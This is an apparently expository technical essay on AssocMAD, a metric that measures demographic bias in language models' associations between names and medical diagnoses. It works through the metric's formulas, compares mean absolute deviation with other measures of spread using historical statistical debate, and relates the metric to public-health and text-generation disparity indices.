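Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many names take more than one. For a name w made up of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_R$, the program multiplies the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

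$$p(w\mid d)=\prod_{r=1}^{R}p(t_r\mid d,t_1,\dots,t_{r-1})$$

Suppose a model splits *Isabella* into *Is* and *abella*. If *Is* has a probability of 0.00002 after the prompt, and *abella* has a probability of 0.4 after *Is*, the name has a probability of 0.00002 × 0.4 = 0.000008.

*RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026), which adapts WEAT to models that generate text, treats words of several tokens differently. It multiplies the first token's probability by the average of the others. If a name's second and third tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, AssocMAD multiplies the first token's probability by 0.05, and *RPAM* multiplies it by 0.3. The joint probability that AssocMAD uses is the probability that the model writes those tokens in that order, but it puts names with unusual spellings at a disadvantage, because models tend to split them into more tokens.

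The association score of a diagnosis d with a group g is the average probability of the group's names (Equation 2 in the benchmark):

$$s(d,g)=\frac{1}{|W_g|}\sum_{w\in W_g}p(w\mid d)$$

Here $W_g$ is the group's set of names, and $|W_g| = 5$ is the number of names. A single name can dominate this average: a score of 6 millionths may come from five names at 6, or from one name at 26 and four at 1. Scoring one model requires about 3.8 million name probabilities, 40 for each diagnosis.

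### From eight scores to one

The next step is to compute the mean absolute deviation of the eight scores. With G for the set of groups and $\mu_d$ for the mean of their scores, Equation 3 is

$$\mathrm{MAD}_d=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\lvert s(d,g)-\mu_d\rvert$$

An invented diagnosis shows how this works. The scores are in millionths, and their mean is 24/8 = 3.

| Group | Score | Distance from the mean |
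|---|---|---|
| White male | 6 | 3 |
| White female | 4 | 1 |
| Black male | 2 | 1 |
| Black female | 2 | 1 |
| Hispanic male | 3 | 0 |
| Hispanic female | 3 | 0 |
| Asian male | 2 | 1 |
| Asian female | 2 | 1 |

The distances add up to 8, so the MAD is 1 millionth. Zhang and colleagues point out that name probabilities can be extremely small, which makes the MAD small too and hard to interpret. Equation 4 therefore divides by the mean:

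$$\mathrm{AssocMAD}_d=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\left\lvert\frac{s(d,g)-\mu_d}{\mu_d}\right\rvert$$

The result for this diagnosis is 1/3, or 0.33, which means that a group's score differs from the mean by a third of the mean on average. The benchmark uses the same symbol for the values before and after the division, but it reports the values after division.

AssocMAD is the unweighted average, or what Zhang and colleagues call the macro mean, of these values over all diagnoses. A rare injury therefore counts as much as asthma, and an ICD-10-CM chapter with many codes counts for more than a chapter with few codes.

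### Sex and ethnicity separately

The eight-group score does not show whether a disparity follows sex, ethnicity or a combination of the two. A single-demographic version (Equation 5) first averages over the attribute that is not under test, then applies the same formula to the groups that remain. For sex, the program averages the probabilities of all 20 male names and of all 20 female names. In the example, this gives

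$$\text{male}=\frac{6+2+3+2}{4}=3.25,\qquad \text{female}=\frac{4+2+3+2}{4}=2.75$$

The mean is still 3, and both values are 0.25 away from it, so the sex-only score is 0.25/3 ≈ 0.08. For ethnicity, the averages are 5 for White, 2 for Black, 3 for Hispanic and 2 for Asian names. Their distances from the mean are 2, 1, 0 and 1, which average 1, so the ethnicity-only score is 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

The eight-group score is also 0.33, not the sum of the two results. White male and White female names are both above the mean, so averaging them cancels none of their deviation. If one were above the mean and the other below, their deviations would partly cancel. If every group has the same number of names, a single-demographic score can therefore equal the eight-group score for a diagnosis but never exceed it. It can also be zero when the eight-group score is high, as in the earlier example where Black women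 and White men scored three times as high as the other two groups.

### The formula with two groups

With only two groups, AssocMAD reduces to the same relative difference as DivDist. Let their association scores be a and b, neither of them negative and at least one above zero. Their mean is (a + b)/2, and both scores lie at the same distance from it:

$$\left\lvert a-\frac{a+b}{2}\right\rvert=\left\lvert b-\frac{a+b}{2}\right\rvert=\frac{\lvert a-b\rvert}{2}$$

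The MAD is therefore |a − b|/2. Dividing it by the mean gives

$$\frac{\lvert a-b\rvert/2}{(a+b)/2}=\frac{\lvert a-b\rvert}{a+b}$$

This is the absolute difference between the two groups, scaled from 0 (equal scores) to 1 (one group has a score of zero). For the sex averages above, it gives 0.5/6 ≈ 0.08, as before. When two groups have a score of r, the larger value is (1 + r)/(1 − r) times the smaller. A score of 0.08 therefore means that male names are about 18% more probable on average than female names, and a score of 0.33 would mean that they are about twice as probable.

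This score uses only the group averages, so unlike WEAT's effect size, it does not depend on how much the names within a group differ.

### Broader diagnosis levels

Zhang and colleagues also report the score for subcategories, categories, blocks and chapters. They do not prompt the model with the titles of these broader units. Instead, the program adds up a group's association scores for all the full codes within the unit, then computes the relative MAD of the eight sums. (In the printed formula, the upper limit of the sum is L, which is also the symbol for the level, but the text makes clear that the sum runs over full codes.)

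Adding the codes' scores before comparing groups lets opposite leanings cancel. Suppose a category has two codes, one with scores of 3 for men and 1 for women, and the other with 1 for men and 3 for women. Each code has a sex-only score of 0.5, so the average at the finest level is 0.5. For the category, the sums are 4 for men and 4 for women, so the score is zero.

A code also has more influence on the sums when the names are more probable after it. If the second code instead has scores of 10 and 30, its relative MAD is still 0.5, but the sums become 13 and 31. The category's score is then 18/44 ≈ 0.41, and the disparity is in the direction of the second code.

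In general, write R for the relative MAD and $\mu_d$ for the mean score of code d across groups. For a unit D, the score cannot exceed the weighted average of its codes' scores:

$$R(D)\le\frac{\sum_{d\in D}\mu_d\,R(d)}{\sum_{d\in D}\mu_d}$$

Deviations with opposite signs cancel in the sum, whereas R(d) takes their absolute values first. This cancellation does not guarantee a lower AssocMAD at broader levels, because the macro mean weights all codes equally. If the codes with large disparities also have the highest name probabilities, the broader score can be higher. The benchmark's headline figure for each model is the unweighted average of its scores at the five levels.

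### What AssocMAD keeps from the IAT and WEAT

| | IAT and WEAT | AssocMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Groups under test | Two, usually with names as examples | Eight, with names as examples |
| Attributes | Two contrasting sets | One diagnosis at a time |
| Association strength | Reaction time or cosine similarity | Probability of a name |
| Comparison | One group with the other | Each group with the mean of all |
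| Divisor of the effect size | Standard deviation | Mean |
| Direction | Shown by the sign | Not shown |
| Significance test | Yes (in WEAT, a permutation test) | None |

AssocMAD keeps the basic idea of inferring bias from the relative strength of associations, and it keeps names as stand-ins for groups.

Losing the sign matters most for diagnoses that only one sex can have. ICD-10-CM marks 3,116 diagnoses as female-only and 529 as male-only, together about 4% of the total. Correctly linking prostate cancer with male names raises a model's AssocMAD, just as an unfounded association would. To recover the direction, Zhang and colleagues add a separate measure, the share of sex-specific diagnoses for which the correct sex has the higher association score by any margin. They have no equivalent for ethnicity because they found no sound way to define ethnicity-specific diagnoses without relying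 on stereotypes.

AssocMAD has no contrasting attribute set, so it does not subtract out a name's base rate, which is the probability the model gives the name regardless of the diagnosis. A probability-based test can avoid this problem. Hodel and colleagues put the name in the prompt and measure the probabilities of two contrasting sets of attribute words as continuations. Because the model does not have to produce the name, a popular name has no automatic advantage. They also kept WEAT's signed effect size, which on three models pointed in the same direction as the human associations in all ten standard tests. However, their test compares only two groups.

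Zhang and colleagues argue that the benchmark needs no significance test because the score covers every diagnosis in ICD-10-CM, not a sample of them. That is correct for diagnoses, but the 40 names are still a small sample of the names each group uses. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the scores with only the top one, two, three or four names per group, which shows how sensitive the scores are to the choice of names, but not how large a disparity would arise by chance. They could have tested this by shuffling the 40 names among the eight groups, as in WEAT's permutation test. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's objection to averaging before a comparison also applies here, since the group averages hide the differences between each group's five names.

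### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

Computing AssocMAD requires the model's probability for each of 40 specific names, even those it would never write. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute these probabilities. Most users of commercial models have access only through an API, which lets a program send prompts and receive replies but returns limited information.

According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the API can return the log probabilities of the tokens in the model's reply. A program can also request the most probable alternatives at each position, but the documented maximum is 20 (*Echoes within the Reasoning*, 2026), so a name with a probability of a few millionths will rarely be among them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) met the same obstacle, since some closed APIs gave probabilities for generated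 tokens but not for text the tester chose. It instead used a weaker test in which two GPT models answered yes or no.

Some models return no probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while others obtained log probabilities from certain models with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's API use Claude models. The interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty.

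A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the names. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), a study of gender bias, recorded pronoun probabilities and also counted answers over ten replies per prompt. For AssocMAD, the number of replies naming someone from a group would replace that group's association score. Suppose 240 replies contain 60 White male, 40 White female, 20 Black male, 20 Black female, 30 Hispanic male, 30 Hispanic female, 20 Asian male and 20 Asian female names. These counts are in the same proportions as the scores in the worked example, so the relative MAD is again 0.33.

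Counting how often each name appears in replies to the open-ended prompt is impractical. With an average probability of 3 millionths per name, one of the 40 names would appear about once in 8,300 replies. Some names might never appear, because many APIs exclude the least probable tokens from sampling. For recent Claude models, Anthropic fixes the cutoff so that the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the total probability. The tester would therefore have to list the 40 names in the prompt, shuffling the order each time, and ask the model to choose one. Because the model would be choosing from a list, the results would not be directly comparable with the published scores.

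AssocMAD also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects models' preferences for particular answers, suggests sampling at high temperature as a possibly less precise substitute for probabilities. However, a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which would lower AssocMAD, so a tester should use a temperature of 1. When a model reasons before it answers, the answer's probability depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) explains. Counting replies still works, but it measures how the model answers after deliberation.

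Counts do make significance tests easy. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) counted how often models linked descriptions of ADHD with men or women, or with gendered names. It used a chi-square test to compare these counts with estimates of the actual sex ratio for each ADHD subtype. The same test could compare the counts for eight groups with equal shares or, where good figures exist, with the disease's actual distribution across those groups.

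The main limit is the number of replies needed. Chance differences between the counts raise the score, especially when there are few replies, and 240 replies for each of 94,739 diagnoses would be about 23 million per model. A tester would probably have to use a sample of diagnoses and then account for sampling error, which the full benchmark avoids.

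## Mean absolute deviation compared with other measures of spread

Zhang and colleagues justify their choice of MAD by calling it "a robust estimate of disparity". In statistics, a measure is robust if a few wrong or extreme values can't change it much, and MAD is not robust in this sense. It is less sensitive to extreme values than the standard deviation, which may be all they meant. But a more robust measure would not necessarily be better, because with only eight groups, an extreme value may be the disparity a tester is looking for.

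### Six measures of spread

David (1998), in *Early Sample Measures of Variability*, attributes the large number of measures of spread to repeated attempts to balance efficiency (precision for a given amount of data) against ease of computation, with some regard for robustness. The six below are the most relevant here. The scores are $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with mean μ and median m.

| Measure | Formula | What raises it |
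|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation (MAD) | $\frac1n\sum_i\lvert x_i-\mu\rvert$ | Distances from the mean, in direct proportion |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2}$ | Distances from the mean, with extra weight on large ones |
| Range | $\max_i x_i-\min_i x_i$ | The gap between the highest and lowest scores only |
| Median absolute deviation | median of the distances $\lvert x_i-m\rvert$ | The typical group's distance from the median |
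| Mean pairwise difference (Gini) | $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j\lvert x_i-x_j\rvert$ | The gaps between all pairs of groups |
| Generalised entropy index | $\frac{1}{n\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right]$ | Ratios to the mean, with more weight on high scores as α rises |

The tester chooses α in the entropy index (α = 0 and α = 1 need separate formulas). With α = 2, the index is half the squared standard deviation divided by the squared mean. The entropy index is the only measure in the table that stays the same when every score doubles.

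Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, surveyed how researchers and software tools summarise differences in a model's performance between groups. They distinguish measures of the extremes, such as the range, from measures of variability, such as MAD. Microsoft's Fairlearn uses the highest and lowest values, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use the generalised entropy index. They list only one earlier paper for MAD and none for the variance (the square of the standard deviation). They also show that sampling noise tends to inflate such measures.

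Two invented sets of eight scores show how much the choice of measure matters. In the first, a model scores 9 for one group and 1 for each of the other seven. In the second, it scores 0.25 for each of four groups and 3.75 for each of the other four. Both sets have a mean of 2.

| Measure | One group singled out | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Standard deviation | 2.65 | 1.75 |
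| Range | 8 | 3.5 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 1.75 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Generalised entropy index (α = 2) | 0.88 | 0.38 |

MAD is the same for both sets because deviations from the mean add up to zero. The total distance of the groups above the mean therefore equals the total distance of those below it, and MAD needs only one of these totals:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{x_i>\mu}(x_i-\mu)$$

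One group that is 7 above the mean adds as much to the MAD as four groups that are each 1.75 above it. A high MAD can therefore come from a model that treats one group very differently or from a model that splits the groups into two clusters.

When one group is singled out, half the MAD comes from the seven groups with identical scores, because the score of 9 pulls the mean up to 2 and leaves each of the seven at a distance of 1. Some statisticians measure distances from the median instead. Only the eighth group then contributes, and the result is 1, lower than the 1.75 for the even split.

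### The case for MAD

In *Revisiting a 90-year-old debate*, Gorard (2004) argues that social scientists should use MAD more often, mainly because it is easy to understand. A MAD of 1.75 means that groups' scores are on average 1.75 from the mean. A standard deviation of 2.65 has no similarly simple interpretation, because it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

Squaring also gives a distant value more influence. In the set with the singled-out group, the score of 9 accounts for half of the total absolute distance (7 of 14 units) but seven eighths of the total squared distance (49 of 56). Gorard, in *Introducing the mean absolute deviation 'effect' size*, later proposed dividing differences between group means by MAD instead of the standard deviation, again because MAD is simpler and more tolerant of extreme values.

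Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, describe this tolerance with influence functions. An influence function gives the effect on a statistic of adding a tiny share of data at a value x. For a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the functions are

$$\text{standard deviation: }\frac{x^2-1}{2},\qquad \text{MAD: }\lvert x\rvert-\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

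The effect grows with the square of x for the standard deviation, but only in proportion to x for MAD. At x = 10, the functions equal 49.5 for the standard deviation and 9.2 for MAD. Relative to each measure's original value (1 for the standard deviation and 0.80 for MAD), the effect on the standard deviation is about four times as large.

The advantage of the mean absolute deviation (MAD) over the standard deviation holds for a large data set with a little contamination, but much of it disappears with only eight groups. If seven groups score 1 and the eighth scores 1 + t, the MAD is 7t/32 and the standard deviation is √7 t/8. Both are proportional to t, so raising the highest score from 9 to 17 doubles both.

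### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

The choice between MAD and the standard deviation has been in dispute since at least 1914, when the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the "simple mean residual irrespective of sign", which is MAD. As Gorard recounts, Eddington had found that it worked better on real observations, contrary to the advice of most textbooks. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (1920), arguing that MAD is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation for strictly normal data. For such data, an analyst using MAD needs 100 observations to get the precision that the standard deviation gives with 88.

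The exact figure for large samples is 1/(π − 2) = 0.876. Estimates based on MAD therefore have a variance 14% higher than those based on the standard deviation (1/0.876 = 1.14), and a standard deviation about 7% higher. Gorard gives 14% as the difference in standard deviation, which makes Fisher's case look stronger than it is.

In 1960 the statistician John Tukey examined what happens when data are not quite normal. In Tukey's example, most values come from a normal distribution, but a small share ε comes from another with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. The formulas that Gerstenberger and Vogel list give the relative efficiency of MAD for this mixture as

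$$E(\varepsilon)=\frac{\dfrac14\left[\dfrac{3(1+80\varepsilon)}{(1+8\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]}{\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{1+8\varepsilon}{(1+2\varepsilon)^2}-1}$$

The numerator is the variance of the estimated standard deviation, divided by the square of the standard deviation and multiplied by the sample size. The denominator is the same calculation for MAD. A ratio above 1 favours MAD.

| Share from the wider distribution | Relative efficiency of MAD |
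|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.00175 | 1.00 |
| 0.008 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.03 |

Fewer than two contaminated values in a thousand are enough to cancel Fisher's advantage. Tukey had put the threshold at 0.008. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) gives Peter Huber's corrected figure of 0.0018, and Gerstenberger and Vogel give a more precise 0.00175. The correction strengthens Tukey's argument, since nobody could detect so little contamination by looking at the data. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) credits Eddington with noticing MAD's practical advantage earlier, and Tukey with recognising the general problem behind it.

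The standard deviation can be more efficient than MAD when values are evenly spread, so Eddington's preference for MAD does not extend to every kind of data. Gorard drew 1,000 samples of ten numbers from the integers 0 to 19 and concluded that MAD was at least as efficient, because the estimates varied by about 1.02 for MAD and 1.03 for the standard deviation. But the true values were 5 and 5.77, so the relative errors were about 20% for MAD and 18% for the standard deviation. Gerstenberger and Vogel likewise found that, for a uniform distribution, the efficiency of MAD relative to the standard deviation is only 0.6 in large samples.

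The dispute has little bearing on AssocMAD. Efficiency measures how well a statistic estimates the spread of a larger population from a sample, whereas CLIMB's eight groups are all the groups it compares. Gorard likewise notes that the supposed advantage of the standard deviation does not arise with population figures. Even if the groups were a sample, eight would be too few for Tukey's result to matter much. In simulations by Gerstenberger and Vogel with eight values per sample, a contamination share of 0.008 gave MAD a relative efficiency of 1.02, compared with 1.35 in large samples.

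### Robustness and the group that stands out

Statisticians often measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can push a statistic beyond any limit when replaced with arbitrary values. A single value can do this to MAD, since the formula 7t/32 rises without limit as t does. That value is an eighth of the data when there are eight scores, but its share approaches zero as the data set grows, so the breakdown point of MAD is zero. The same is true of the standard deviation, the range and the mean pairwise difference. Hampel lists MAD among the measures that are not robust, and Gerstenberger and Vogel agree, although they consider it more robust than the standard deviation.

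The median absolute deviation is robust to extreme values. In a large data set, nearly half the values can be arbitrarily extreme without making it arbitrarily large. With eight scores, three such values cannot make it arbitrarily large, but four can.

For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, however, the median absolute deviation is zero, because the median is 1 and seven of the eight distances from it are zero. It would be zero even if the model singled out three groups, provided the other five had identical scores. Real scores are rarely identical, so in practice the result would be small rather than zero, but it would still barely depend on how far the exceptional groups were from the rest. The median absolute deviation could therefore show little disparity in a model that gave one ethnic group's names nine times the probability of any other group's.

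Statisticians developed robust measures mainly to deal with errors. Hampel estimated that 5–10% of the values in a typical data set are wrong, through mistakes such as misplaced decimal points and copying errors, and wanted methods that describe the bulk of the data despite them. But in a test for bias, the groups outside the bulk may be the main finding. Hampel also warned that robust methods can be unsuitable when the members of a population really do differ greatly, as with incomes. Huber calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of one below 5%.

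A tester could still report the median absolute deviation alongside MAD. According to Huber, Tukey recommended using both classical and robust methods and thinking hard when their results differ. A MAD of 1.75 next to a median absolute deviation of 0 would be a good reason to look at the individual groups.

Robustness seems more useful one step earlier, when AssocMAD averages the probabilities of the five names in each group. One name might have an unusually high probability because it is also an ordinary word or belongs to somebody famous. Taking the median of the five would limit the effect of such a name without hiding a group whose names are all unusually probable. But it would also discard information about how often the model writes the more popular names, so it would work best as a check on the mean.

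### Shifts that leave MAD unchanged

MAD also stays the same under some changes between groups. For example, the scores 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a mean of 2, and every score is 1 away from it, so the MAD and the standard deviation are both 1. If one unit moves from the second group to the first, the scores become 4, 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first group's distance from the mean rises from 1 to 2, and the second group's falls from 1 to 0. The distances still total 8, so the MAD is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to √1.25 ≈ 1.12.

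Mean absolute deviation also stays the same when one group's score rises and another's falls by the same amount, as long as both groups stay on the same side of the mean. If White men's and White women's names are both above the mean, a model could shift probability from the women's names to the men's without changing the eight-group score. The shift might show up in the separate score for sex, which is one reason to report both scores.

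The mean pairwise difference does respond, rising from 1 to 1.19 in this example, because it compares the groups with one another and not just with the mean. Gerstenberger and Vogel recommend it over both MAD and the standard deviation. For normal data, it is 98% as efficient as the standard deviation, and it is about as robust to extreme values as MAD. Their version doesn't compare each value with itself, so it divides by n(n − 1) instead of n², which makes it 8/7 as large for eight groups.

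Despite this difference, the two measures can't be far apart. Write Δ for the mean pairwise difference over all n² ordered pairs, including each group paired with itself. Then

$$\mathrm{MAD}\le\Delta\le 2\,\mathrm{MAD}$$

For the lower bound, a group's distance from the mean is the absolute value of its average signed difference from all groups. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so

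$$\lvert x_i-\mu\rvert=\left\lvert\frac1n\sum_j(x_i-x_j)\right\rvert\le\frac1n\sum_j\lvert x_i-x_j\rvert$$

Averaging both sides over i gives MAD on the left and Δ on the right.

The upper bound follows from the fact that the direct distance between two scores is never longer than the route through the mean:

$$\lvert x_i-x_j\rvert\le\lvert x_i-\mu\rvert+\lvert x_j-\mu\rvert$$

Averaging over all pairs gives Δ on the left and 2 MAD on the right, since each of the two terms there averages to MAD.

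Δ equals MAD when the scores take only two values, as in both sets compared at the start. Δ is less than twice MAD unless all scores are equal, because each score's difference from itself is zero. Leaving these self-pairs out of the second inequality lowers the limit to 2(n − 1)/n times MAD, or 1.75 times for eight groups. Scores of 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 reach that limit, with a MAD of 0.25 and a Δ of 0.4375. So for eight groups, if one model's MAD for a diagnosis is more than 1.75 times another's, Δ ranks the two models in the same order as MAD does.

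### Average and worst cases on Twitter

In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) used two measures because no single one covers both the average and the worst case. They wanted to know whether a platform without demographic data could use overall inequality between users as a proxy for disparities between groups.

The data were 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 174,600 users whose accounts earlier researchers had matched to US voter records. For each day, Ghosh and colleagues computed the average number of likes and retweets per author in each group. They grouped the authors by gender, race, age or political view, and then by pairs of these attributes. MAD measured the average disparity. For the worst case they used inverse min/max:

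$$\mathrm{IMM}=1-\frac{\text{lowest group average}}{\text{highest group average}}$$

IMM is zero when all groups have the same average and approaches 1 when the lowest average is tiny compared with the highest. Like the range, it does not depend on the groups in between.

They compared both measures with two that require no demographic data, the Gini coefficient and the share of engagement going to the top 1% of authors. The Gini coefficient is the mean pairwise difference between individuals divided by twice their mean. It can stay the same even when disparities between groups change. In a toy example with six people in two groups, swapping the resources of two people from different groups left the Gini coefficient at 0.25 but reduced the MAD from 13.33 to zero.

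On Twitter, the measures tended to rise and fall together. The rank correlation between MAD and the two inequality measures was as high as 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs of attributes. The correlations for IMM were weaker but mostly positive, and those for political view alone were low and not significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that overall inequality can be a useful proxy for average disparities when a platform can't measure those disparities directly. They also stress that these correlations do not show that reducing inequality would reduce disparities.

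MAD's lack of robustness may explain part of the result. A single very popular tweet can raise both the inequality between authors and the average for its author's group on the same day, particularly if the group is small. The MAD then rises along with the Gini coefficient even if nothing has changed for most members of any group. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of very popular accounts from demographic disparities.

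The comparison between MAD and IMM is also uneven, because MAD was not divided by the mean. If every tweet received twice as many likes and retweets, MAD would double, while IMM, the Gini coefficient and the top 1% share would stay the same. Daily changes in MAD therefore partly reflect how active Twitter was that day, so MAD's stronger correlations do not show that overall inequality tracks average disparities better than worst-case ones.

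## What dividing by the mean changes

Zhang and colleagues divide each diagnosis's MAD by the mean because tiny name probabilities make the undivided figure hard to interpret. The division also changes how much each diagnosis contributes to the final average. Suppose the eight groups average 3 millionths after one diagnosis and 3 billionths after another, and the less probable names are ten times as unequal relative to their mean. In billionths, the invented figures are:

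| Diagnosis | Mean score | MAD | Relative MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names more probable | 3,000 | 300 | 0.10 |
| Names less probable | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two | | 151.5 | 0.55 |

Without dividing by the mean, the diagnosis followed by more probable names mostly determines the average. Removing all disparity among the names after the other diagnosis would lower the average only from 151.5 to 150. With the division, both diagnoses have equal weight, and the same change would lower the average from 0.55 to 0.05.

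Equal weight makes sense if an unfounded association matters just as much after a diagnosis that rarely leads the model to write a name. But tiny scores now count in full, even if they are mostly noise. If all eight groups should have a score of 3 billionths and an error adds 3 billionths to one of them, the relative MAD is 0.19 instead of zero. When the scores are 3 millionths, the same error produces a relative MAD of only 0.0002.

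A tester could instead add up the MADs of all diagnoses and divide once by the sum of the means. In the example this gives 303/3,003, or about 0.10, so the result again depends mostly on the more probable names. A large gap between this figure and AssocMAD would suggest that the disparity comes mainly from diagnoses after which the model rarely writes these names.

### The score as a sum of shares

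As the comparison with DivDist showed, the relative MAD depends only on how the groups divide up the total. With $s_j$ for the score of group j, μ for the mean of the n scores and $p_j$ for the group's share of their sum, it is

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lvert\frac{s_j}{\mu}-1\right\rvert=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lvert p_j-\frac1n\right\rvert$$

Half of the relative MAD is the Hoover index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the fraction of all income that would have to move from people above the mean to people below it to make all incomes equal. In the worked example for AssocMAD, the eight scores were 6, 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2, with a relative MAD of 0.33. To make these scores equal, 3 units would have to move from White men's names and 1 from White women's names to the groups below the mean. That is 4 of the 24 units, or 0.17.

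Half of the sum is also the total variation distance between the actual shares and equal shares, which is the largest difference between the two in the combined share of any set of groups. The two White groups together have 10/24 of the total, or 0.42, and equal shares would give them 0.25. The difference is again 0.17, and no other set of groups has a larger one.

### A maximum that rises with the number of groups

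The shares above 1/n exceed it by the same total amount as the others fall short, so R is twice the total excess. If k groups are above 1/n, their shares add up to at most 1, and equal shares would give them k/n. Therefore

$$R=2\sum_{p_j>1/n}\left(p_j-\frac1n\right)\le 2\left(1-\frac kn\right)\le 2\left(1-\frac1n\right)$$

The score reaches this maximum when one group has the whole total. The maximum is 1 for two groups, 1.5 for four and 1.75 for eight. A score of 1 is the worst possible result for sex, but with eight groups it could mean that four of them share the whole total equally.

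Scores for different numbers of groups therefore need rescaling before we can compare how close they are to the worst case. Dividing each score by the maximum for its number of groups puts them all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, the score for sex stays at 0.08, the score for ethnicity falls from 0.33 to 0.22, and the eight-group score falls from 0.33 to 0.19.

Rescaled scores are still not comparable in every respect. If half the groups score twice as high as the other half, the relative MAD is 0.33 for two, four or eight groups, but the rescaled scores are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.19. The relative MAD before rescaling is the better measure of how far a typical group is from the mean.

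### Related measures for health, text and images

Public health has had a very similar measure since at least 2002. Pearcy and Keppel (2002), in *A Summary Measure of Health Disparity*, proposed the index of disparity for tracking a US government goal of eliminating health disparities. With $r_j$ for the rate of a disease or behaviour in group j and $r_{\text{total}}$ for the rate in the whole population, it is

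$$\mathrm{ID}=\frac{100}{r_{\text{total}}}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert r_j-r_{\text{total}}\rvert$$

Apart from the percentage scale, this index differs from the relative MAD only in its reference point. It uses the rate in the whole population, which gives larger groups more weight, while AssocMAD uses the unweighted mean of the groups. The results can be very different. In 1998, tuberculosis rates per 100,000 Americans were 2.3 for White people, 12.6 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 13.6 for Hispanic people, 17.8 for Black people and 36.6 for Asians and Pacific Islanders. The overall rate was only 6.8 because the White group was by far the largest. The index was therefore 170.3%, above the 160% maximum for the relative MAD of five groups. Using the mean of the five rates, 16.6, gives 51%.

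Changing the reference point can even reverse a ranking. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk, Lynch et al., 2005) compared the shares of mothers in five ethnic groups who had no prenatal care in the first three months of pregnancy. When the reference point was the mean of the groups, the relative disparity was 23% in Maine and 25% in Mississippi. When it was the rate for all mothers, the disparity was 70% in Maine and 30% in Mississippi. White women had 95% of the births in Maine, so the state's overall rate was close to theirs and far from those of some smaller groups.

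Pearcy also contributed to this later report, which warns that unweighted distances from a weighted mean may be as confusing as they are informative. AssocMAD is better defined on this point because it weights every group equally, both in the mean and in the average distance from it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) also measures distances from the overall average. *Annex 11. Overview of summary measures of health inequality* lists a second version of the index that weights each group's distance by its share of the population. This version equals DivDist with population shares as the reference, because it adds up the gaps between each group's share of the cases and its share of the population.

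The most similar measure for text comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark usually called HELM. For a term such as *mathematician*, HELM counts the words for each group in the model outputs that contain the term, converts the counts to shares, and computes the total variation distance from equal shares. It then averages the results over many terms, much as AssocMAD averages over diagnoses. In HELM's example, three male words and one female word give a distance of 0.25, which corresponds to a relative MAD of 0.5.

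HELM adds up the counts for all the words on a group's list, so lists of unequal length distort the result. The printed lists have 20 Asian, 20 White and 16 Hispanic surnames. A model that wrote all 56 surnames equally often would score 0.05 instead of zero. AssocMAD avoids this problem by averaging over each group's names. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package, implements the HELM measure, which is half the relative MAD of the generated text.

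Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, applied MAD to models that generate images from text. For a prompt such as "a computer programmer", a language model proposes attributes that might be biased and writes variants of the prompt, for instance with a male and a female programmer. The researchers generate 48 images for each prompt. They then score how similar the images for the original prompt are to those for each variant, on a scale from 0 to 1. With K variants, the bias score is

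$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{MAD}}{\mathrm{MAD}_K}},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_K=\frac{2(K-1)}{K^2}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_K$ is the MAD of a list with a single 1 and otherwise zeros. This normalisation allows for the number of variants but does not divide by the mean of the scores. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 therefore give the same result as 0.3 and 0.1, namely 0.45, although the relative MAD is 0.14 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

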